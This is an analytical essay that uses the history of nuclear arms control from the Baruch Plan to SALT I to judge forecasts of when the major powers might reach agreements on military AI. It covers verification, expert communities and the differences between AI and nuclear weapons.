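# From the Baruch Plan to SALT: what the delay in nuclear arms control implies for forecasts of military AI agreements

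## The record from the Baruch Plan to SALT, 1946 to 1972

Arms control is any agreed restraint between states on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. It may be a binding treaty or a political promise, and it need not involve disarmament. Most nuclear agreements of the Cold War did not require states to give up any existing bombs. The effort to control nuclear weapons began on 14 June 1946, when the United States told a commission of the new United Nations that it would give up its atomic bombs once an international body controlled the technology. The Soviet Union would not accept this offer, known as the Baruch Plan after the delegate who made it. The two countries agreed to restrict nuclear testing in August 1963. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they set the first limits on their long-range missiles and on the defences against them.

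The delay in nuclear arms control is relevant to forecasts about military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for anything from intelligence analysis and targeting to autonomous weapons and nuclear command. A forecaster using the nuclear case has to decide which agreement ended the delay, and that depends on what each agreement restricted.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and what Baruch did to it

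In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson to work out an American position. The committee passed the technical side to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power agency), with J. Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist. They first considered a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors, the idea most people had in mind, but rejected it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that civil and military nuclear work share most of their stages, so a state could build the whole industry lawfully and then use it to make bombs. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need an estimated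 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors who did no research of their own could also hardly look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosion), and lead the field in research. States would keep the safer activities under licence. This would make verification (checking that other parties comply) much easier, because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and the existence of any other would be evidence of a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no state gained too much if the scheme collapsed. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports the consultants'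 estimate that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat.

The consultants had much less to offer on how to move from an American monopoly to this arrangement. Their first draft hardly dealt with the transition, and they added a section on stages only because Acheson's committee insisted. That section, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, left the timetable to negotiation and assured American readers that the existing plants would stay on US soil throughout. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still be ahead. Acheson's covering letter added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

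President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present these proposals. Baruch's main addition was swift punishment for any state that held a bomb illegally or seized one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment, although the United States had itself wanted the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter a year earlier. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, he also specified that bomb-making would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of only after a control system was operating effectively with its punishments in place. Baruch inherited this sequence from the consultants, but he made it an explicit public condition.

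Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* identifies one major change, enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify several: Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, when the United States would have revealed little in return. They call the survey a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. The open dispute over the Security Council veto mattered less than it seemed to because, as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose between war and acquiescence whatever the voting rules.

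### Why the talks failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same elements in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Committees would then study how to check compliance, each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the proposal amounted to American disarmament in exchange for a promise. In a cable from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called the proposal disingenuous and said the basic issue was inspection.

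Neither government gave way on the order, but the Soviet side did change its wording. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asking Stalin in November 1946 for permission to propose permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, because the Americans were exploiting the Soviet silence on the subject. Stalin agreed, but Moscow could veto any inspection that answered to the Council. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report built on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so its abstention was enough to defeat it.

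Discussion continued for almost three more years. Wu describes a session in the second year in which the Soviet delegation wanted the "destruction" of bombs, while the majority wanted their "disposal", meaning dismantling the mechanism and putting the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The American delegate objected that the fuel was the dangerous part, but his Soviet colleague would not discuss control of the fuel apart from destruction of the weapons. The group could not agree on a definition. The Commission reported deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

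Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. One cause was inherent in the problem. Monitoring open enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreign officers where Soviet plants and mines were, and therefore what to bomb, while monitoring discreet enough for Moscow would have given Washington too little information. Carrying out an agreement in stages raised a similar difficulty, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would give something up, and the other could then decline to do the same.

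Neither government wanted the deal very much. The United States had sent most of its army home (nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, in Wu's figures) and counted on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor to produce a bomb quickly. Many American officials shared his confidence, so an arms race looked distant and winnable to them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control, in what the Department of Energy describes as a rare candid exchange.

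Wu puts more of the blame for the Baruch Plan's failure on poor diplomacy, including an excessive American reliance on a technical scheme and too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that policymaking was muddled but doubt that doing it better would have changed the result. They think a different outcome would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers. The Soviet documents released since Wu wrote tend to support their view. Gromyko, looking back forty years later, was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. His recollection is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the crash programme and the cables. It is still uncertain which terms Stalin would have refused, since nobody offered him a plan that stopped American production at the start.

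### Attempts in the 1950s

The argument over whether verification or prohibition should come first continued after the Commission ended. In November 1951 the Western powers proposed that states disclose and verify all their forces, including atomic weapons, in stages, and the Soviet Union responded by again proposing a convention to prohibit the bomb, according to a US government chronology that the rights group ICAAD has put online.

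President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 8 December 1953 avoided the dispute by proposing an international agency that would spread civil nuclear technology and leaving disarmament for later. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened on that basis in 1957. It checks that civil material stays in civil use, whereas the Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the material. The consultants had based their plan partly on uranium being scarce, but *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that by the time the agency opened, prospectors had found so much uranium that owning the world's mines was no longer practical.

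In May 1955 the Soviet Union surprised the other members of a UN disarmament subcommittee in London by accepting Western figures for force ceilings (1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China). It also agreed to put off the complete nuclear ban until states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts, and proposed stationing observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. It conceded that a government could now hide nuclear material from any inspectorate, which made total abolition unverifiable. The United States did not take up the offer, and at the Geneva summit on 21 July Eisenhower proposed Open Skies instead, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leaders called it espionage. In September the American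 delegate placed a reservation on all his government's earlier disarmament positions, including those that the Soviet Union had just accepted.

After this both sides turned to partial measures. At the London talks of March to September 1957, the Soviet Union offered to suspend nuclear tests for two or three years, with monitoring posts on its own soil. The Western governments would suspend tests only as part of a package that also ended the production of fissile material for weapons. The Soviet Union had far fewer bombs than the United States and did not want to freeze the stock of material. The subcommittee that held the talks never met again.

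Testing then became a separate subject of negotiation. In July and August 1958 scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva as a Conference of Experts to assess whether one state could detect another's nuclear explosions. They reported that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, together with visits to suspicious sites, could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiations on a test ban treaty opened on 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing at about the same time, with the last Soviet test on 3 November. They did so through parallel announcements, without a binding agreement. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed, and the talks stalled over how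 many site visits each side would allow. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States two weeks later.

### What governments signed, and how long it took

The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 was the first agreement of the period with a nuclear clause. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, banned military bases and weapons tests there, and prohibited nuclear explosions of any kind. Each party may send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union had resisted such inspections on its own territory for thirteen years, but accepted them in Antarctica, where it had nothing to hide.

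In June 1963 the two powers set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It was a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Seven weeks later they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests so long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. These were the only tests that were hard to detect from afar, so exempting them let the negotiators drop on-site inspections. The treaty ended fallout from American, British and Soviet tests, but it did little to slow warhead development, since both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere.

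The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit and the moon. It does not cover ballistic missiles, which only pass through space. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection of their civil nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promise not to transfer them to others. They also agree to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race, but the treaty sets no deadline and no limit on the number of weapons. No state had placed nuclear weapons on the deep seabed when a 1971 treaty banned them there.

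On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had unlimited duration and restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement, which people usually mean by SALT I, ran for five years. It froze land-based intercontinental launchers at the number already built or under construction, 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, and capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry. Compliance with both agreements was to be checked by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, so no one had to enter the other side's territory. Each country agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors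 or deliberately hide things from them.

| Agreement | Signed | Years since 14 June 1946 | What it limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 December 1959 | 13.5 | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica |
| Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 | 17.0 | Nothing (communication only) |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 17.1 | Tests in the air, in space and under water |
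| Outer Space Treaty | 27 January 1967 | 20.6 | Nuclear weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 22.0 | Spread of weapons to further states |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 25.9 | Missile launchers and missile defences |

These delays average a little over 19 years, which may be why "two decades" sounds right as a summary. But the agreement closest to the twenty-year mark, the Outer Space Treaty, prohibited something neither side had deployed, so anyone using the figure should specify what kind of agreement they mean.

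If a substantive agreement is one that limits what major military powers may build, test, deploy or use, the Antarctic Treaty literally qualifies. It was signed thirteen and a half years after Baruch's speech, but it required its signatories to give up almost nothing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 17 years after the speech, is a better candidate for the first real restraint, because it stopped three governments from doing something they had been doing on a large scale. The size of arsenals, which Baruch had set out to control, was not limited until 1972, and then only by a ceiling on launchers. The unsigned test moratorium of 1958 complicates all these counts. It began a little over twelve years after the speech and was stricter than the 1963 treaty because it also covered underground tests, but it collapsed in under three years.

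The starting point is open to argument too. Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only one country had nuclear weapons, so a bargain between two nuclear powers was impossible. Counting from that test shortens the delay to about 14 years for the test ban and just under 23 for SALT I.

Contemporaries also disagreed about what the negotiations had achieved. Wu's study came out in August 1972, three months after the Moscow summit. In the foreword, Clement Zablocki, the congressman whose subcommittee had commissioned it, saw hope that the arms race might soon end. In the introduction, Wu wrote that the negotiations of 1946 "got nowhere then and have made little progress since."

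### The arsenals in the meantime

*Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, 2010) gives the count that most scholars use. Its American figures come from declassified government totals, but its Soviet figures are estimates, so the Soviet column below is less certain.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1963 | about 28,100 | about 4,200 |
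| 1972 | about 26,500 | about 14,500 |

When Baruch spoke, the weapons he proposed to abolish would have fitted in one building. The United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 32,000 by the time of the test ban and about 41,000 by SALT I. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing another compilation, put the combined total at more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Each round of talks in the 1950s dealt with a larger stockpile than the one before. Most of the American growth came in a few years, and the fastest build-up came just after the London talks and the Conference of Experts. The American stockpile grew by about 5,000 weapons in 1959 and by more than 6,000 in 1960, according to Norris and Kristensen, while the test moratorium was in force.

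The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 nuclear weapons in 1967, then fell as the armed forces retired older ones, though no treaty required them to. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between the test ban and SALT I and kept growing afterwards. The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers, but both countries were learning to put several warheads on each missile, so they could add thousands of weapons without breaking it. Summerscales notes that by the mid-1980s the arms race had produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons worldwide.

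## The case that early failure does not rule out later agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972, although earlier talks had failed. In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to accept a UN commission's plan for the bomb, and in 1957 the London talks ended without a signed agreement. A forecaster in either year could reasonably have predicted that the two powers would never limit nuclear weapons. Several people who study military AI conclude that stalled talks are weak evidence about whether governments will eventually agree.

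If early talks on a new weapon usually fail whether or not an agreement follows, their failure should change a forecast only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives even odds that two rivals will limit some weapon within thirty years, and that the first decade is fruitless in four out of five cases that end in agreement and in every case that does not. Ten fruitless years then lower the chance of agreement from 50 per cent to about 44. If only one successful case in five began so badly, the same ten years would lower it to 17 per cent. The nuclear case proves that an agreement can follow a fruitless decade, but it cannot establish how often that happens. A fruitless decade also always counts more heavily against an agreement soon than against one eventually.

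Rivalry between the United States and China, another common reason for pessimism, does not by itself rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962 and signed the test ban ten months later. The United States and China, by contrast, trade heavily, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that their presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI.

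The AI talks are also still fairly young. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls progress in the CCW "halting, at best". In 1958, twelve years after Baruch's speech, the superpowers had not signed a nuclear arms control agreement either.

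Bans on other weapons offer some support. Erickson notes in *Changing History?* that people considered the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines impossible less than a decade before governments concluded it. Ten years later, a group of states tired of vetoes in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the group's success to an agreed goal, a two-year deadline, voting in place of consensus, and seats for civil society groups. The cluster munitions treaty has 111 signatories. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both bans, so neither limits what the major military powers do.

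### Maas on norms and experts

Maas (2019) developed this view further in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* He argued that the nuclear record contradicts two common assumptions, that an AI arms race is inevitable and that states will ignore any call for restraint that conflicts with their perceived interests.

Part of his case is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon to new states once they become institutions. A norm against acquiring a weapon starts as only an opinion and gains force when governments write it into a treaty, have an agency check compliance, and organise their laws and industries around it. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government that built a bomb broke no general rule. Afterwards, a member that wanted one had to hide the work from inspectors or announce that it was leaving. The treaty also gave members' neighbours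 less reason to start their own programmes. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; nine have them today. The treaty was not the only cause, since American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less need for a bomb. For AI, the argument would mean that an early rule could slow the spread of the most dangerous systems even if it came too late to restrain the leading powers.

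For the states that already have the weapon, Maas thinks organised communities of experts can bring governments to arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 survey of how scholars use the comparison, finds that several turn to expert communities, along with norms and confidence-building measures, where formal verification looks intractable.

### How the strategists' ideas reached a treaty

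Maas drew the mechanism from the political scientist Emanuel Adler. The central actor in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) is an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt.

The American community formed in the 1950s from physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories and from economists and mathematicians, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling and others developed such concerns into a general theory. They thought the main danger came from military forces that gave an advantage to whichever side struck first, and that two enemies could both gain by limiting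 those forces while keeping enough weapons to deter each other. Making a world with bombs more stable in this way required much less trust than abolishing the bomb, which Baruch and Gromyko had both proposed.

Under this theory, limiting missile defences became a way to limit offensive missiles. A government with a shield over its cities might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through.

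Most of this theory dates from 1958 to 1960. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. By then some members of the community were advising the White House. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose first members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner had just helped run a government study of how to defend the population, and had concluded from it that no defence could protect Americans in a global nuclear war. He became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

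The ideas also had to reach Moscow. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts found Soviet military planners uninterested in them. Much of the contact took place at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957. At the early 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A Soviet-American study group began meeting the following year and continued for a decade. In the United States, the scientists publicly opposed the country's missile-defence programme. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported the programme, complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke out on defence opposed it. The ABM Treaty of 1972 put the scientists' central idea into law.

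Pugwash and Eisenhower's committee both began in 1957, the year the London talks collapsed. A forecaster who watched only the diplomacy would have missed them, which is probably the best argument against treating a stalled negotiation as strong evidence against a later agreement.

It is harder to establish how much the experts caused. Adler lists other Soviet motives for signing, including fear of America's technological lead, a wish to make parity official, and a hope of saving money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how people in Washington supported the ABM Treaty for incompatible reasons, some as a step towards disarmament, some for stability, and some for the advantage it might give the United States. The experts gave governments a workable design, but governments still had to want it. The experts' influence also did not last. By 1985, Schelling thought arms control had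 "gone off the tracks" (Cameron 2020).

### Technical groundwork for AI

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI scientists to take on the role physicists had in the 1950s. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures and research on what a later treaty would need.

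Verification is the largest gap. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Engineers built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can establish that a military AI system will not escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz suggest working out which parts of such a system rivals could safely open to inspection: its code, training data, logs or the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. They also suspect, but leave others to test, that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in general-purpose ones. If so, a treaty could measure and cap computing power.

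The Conference of Experts did this kind of work for the test ban in 1958. AI now has a forum for it too, at least for its effects on nuclear and biological weapons. In April 2026 more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar in California. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) names Pugwash as the inspiration for the meeting. The organisers have published seven principles, including one that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

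It is doubtful whether AI researchers can act as the nuclear strategists did. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, their goals and data suit existing institutions, they get involved early, and they are more credible and united than their opponents. He thought AI researchers met most of these. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after staff protests. He was least confident about unity, because researchers willing to work with the military might prove the more cohesive group. Several leading AI companies have since formed partnerships with defence contractors, so his doubt looks well founded. But complete unity may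 not be necessary, since Adler's arms controllers were themselves factions that agreed mainly on whom they opposed.

### Narrow first steps between Washington and Beijing

The diplomatic proposals of 2026 are deliberately small. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS before the May summit, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed building on the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials and experts would first work out what that means in practice, then extend the talks to conventional weapons, and shared norms might come later. The two militaries could discuss, for example, what should happen if an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with one from the other, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

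Some critics reject even this. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. Stokes and Remler accept that Beijing has a poor record, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but reply that talks about accidents do not constrain American capabilities. That is a fair answer for talks, but it would not work for an agreement that limited weapons, where cheating becomes a serious problem.

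MacCarthy and Schonander, writing after the summit, want even less. They propose that the two sides regularly exchange methods for testing AI models and reducing their risks, without bargaining, and discuss red lines only after rebuilding some trust. They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into trade and politics.

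In his 2019 article, Maas also expects many military AI systems to suffer "normal accidents", failures that arise from a system's complexity even when everyone follows the rules. He considers assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate against them. A promise to keep a human in charge is the most popular first step and may be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to agree on, but it may do little about the accidents that worry them both.

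### What would count against the view

Someone can respond to any failure to reach agreement by saying that it has not happened yet. They could cite the Baruch Plan to say this about military AI in 2035 and again in 2050. The nuclear case is also a convenient example because it is famous partly for having ended in treaties. Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. States signed a convention banning them in 1972, but it still has no effective verification system, so anyone who said in 1982 that one would come later has so far been wrong for more than forty years.

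If the claim is only that agreement remains possible, no outcome can refute it, so it is useless for forecasting. A loose definition of success creates the same problem. Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, argues that governance need not take the form of a comprehensive worldwide treaty to count. This is sensible policy advice, but if every declaration or dialogue counts, the optimists can hardly be proved wrong. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose could succeed completely and still not be evidence for arms control, since they say arms control should not be its aim.

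The expert-community argument is easier to test because it describes a mechanism. American strategists worked out their theory between 1958 and 1960, and by 1967 the US Secretary of Defense was urging Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. A similar interval for AI researchers, counted from the Asilomar meeting, would end in the mid-2030s. If neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a limit prepared by such experts by then, people who hold this view could accept that the mechanism is not working for AI. The narrow-steps proposal should show results sooner. Working-level talks ought to produce something specific within a few years, such as an agreed procedure for reporting an accident. Repeated meetings that end as Geneva did would count against the proposal.

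A crisis would be another test, since Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires one. If an AI system caused a dangerous military incident between major powers and they had still agreed on nothing two years later, the comparison with the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban would be much weaker.

Wan and colleagues think there may be an opening for agreement, but only before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no state can accept limits on them. On that account, waiting is risky, because it would be too late to agree on limits once the major powers' war plans depended on such systems.

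The nuclear delays suggest outer dates for an AI agreement. If we count from the first CCW discussions in 2014, an agreement that took as long as the test ban would arrive in 2031, and one that took as long as SALT I would arrive in 2040. Missing the first date would prove little, but a delay past 2040 would be longer than the nuclear precedent supports.

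## The case that the nuclear timetable does not carry over to AI

The dates of 2031 and 2040 rest on the assumption that time will make agreement possible for AI, as it did for nuclear weapons. Sceptics think Washington and Moscow could eventually agree because nuclear weapons are rare and expensive, governments own all of them, and nobody else has a use for them. AI is mostly commercial software, and the sceptics do not expect another twenty years to give it those features. If they are right, the nuclear delay does not help predict when an AI agreement might come.

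### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI, but they also list the ways the comparison fails, including ownership. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the US military often led innovation during the Cold War and passed the results to industry, but now relies on industry for innovation.

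Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed, because a government can evidently restrain private developers when it wants to. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release.

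AI had also spread widely before anyone tried to control it. In the 1940s nuclear technology existed at a few sites and its economic value was unclear. AI is already used across the economy, much of the research is public, and newcomers can enter the field more cheaply. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a small group of suppliers can refuse to sell. The closest thing in AI is the advanced chip, which comes mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken restricted chips to China on a large scale, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

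This is a good objection to an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is a weaker objection to an AI version of SALT I, which did not depend on denying weapons or technology to other countries.

The danger from AI is also harder to see. Everyone at the UN in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtle, dependent on theory, and liable to sound far-fetched. Even deaths may not make the danger clear. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation which found that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Campaigners and generals can therefore disagree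 about whether to blame AI or poor record-keeping. Washington gave a similar explanation before Maven existed, when it blamed an out-of-date map for the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The most important difference for the timetable is probably strategic value. Once a state can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, extra warheads add little, so it gives up little by accepting a limit on them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little. If each improvement is always worth as much as the last, governments will be as reluctant to stop in 2040 as they are now.

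Those who doubt the nuclear comparison disagree about how a lead in AI translates into advantage. The AI Frontiers commentary describes the value of AI as continuous, with nothing like the jump from having no bomb to having one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers the possibility that a large enough lead would become permanent, in which case the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. A sceptic has to choose between these views because they have opposite implications for a treaty. If advantage builds up gradually, fairly loose verification might be enough, since a rival who cheats a little gains a little, whereas hardly any inspection would be strict enough if a lead can become permanent.

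A few of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list favour AI agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Today's great powers know far more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe think their interests conflict less completely.

### Why AI would be hard to inspect

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* summarises a common sceptical argument that AI is unusually hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology from the civilian world. That cannot be the whole explanation, since states have limited warships, aircraft and rockets, all of which have civilian counterparts. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, have a more precise theory of when civilian uses hinder arms control.

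The argument starts from a dilemma that helped sink the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Two features of a technology determine how bad this dilemma is.

The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions. This depends on whether they look different, whether factories make them differently, whether armed forces deploy them in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas a fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The harder it is to tell the versions apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

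The other feature, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they need to verify the treaty. At a uranium plant, they learn very little about the rest of the military. At a drone factory, they might discover weaknesses in drones that the treaty does not cover, how many drones the country could build in a war, and trade secrets.

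Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970, early satellites: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

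Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Spacecraft are the most instructive because they changed category. The first satellites had only a few uses, and American intelligence could distinguish scientific ones from any that carried weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. The same governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain the failure.

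AI also seems to belong in the dead zone. Telling a military system from a commercial one may require examining the code, and few governments would allow that because the same methods are used in so many weapons and products. According to the theory, this problem will remain even after both sides understand the technology and want a limit.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count that case as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance with the treaty, but a forecaster asking only whether governments will sign something would count it as evidence against the theory. They also left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve weapons. AI looks more like those technologies than like a tank, so applying the theory to AI extends it beyond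 the cases they tested.

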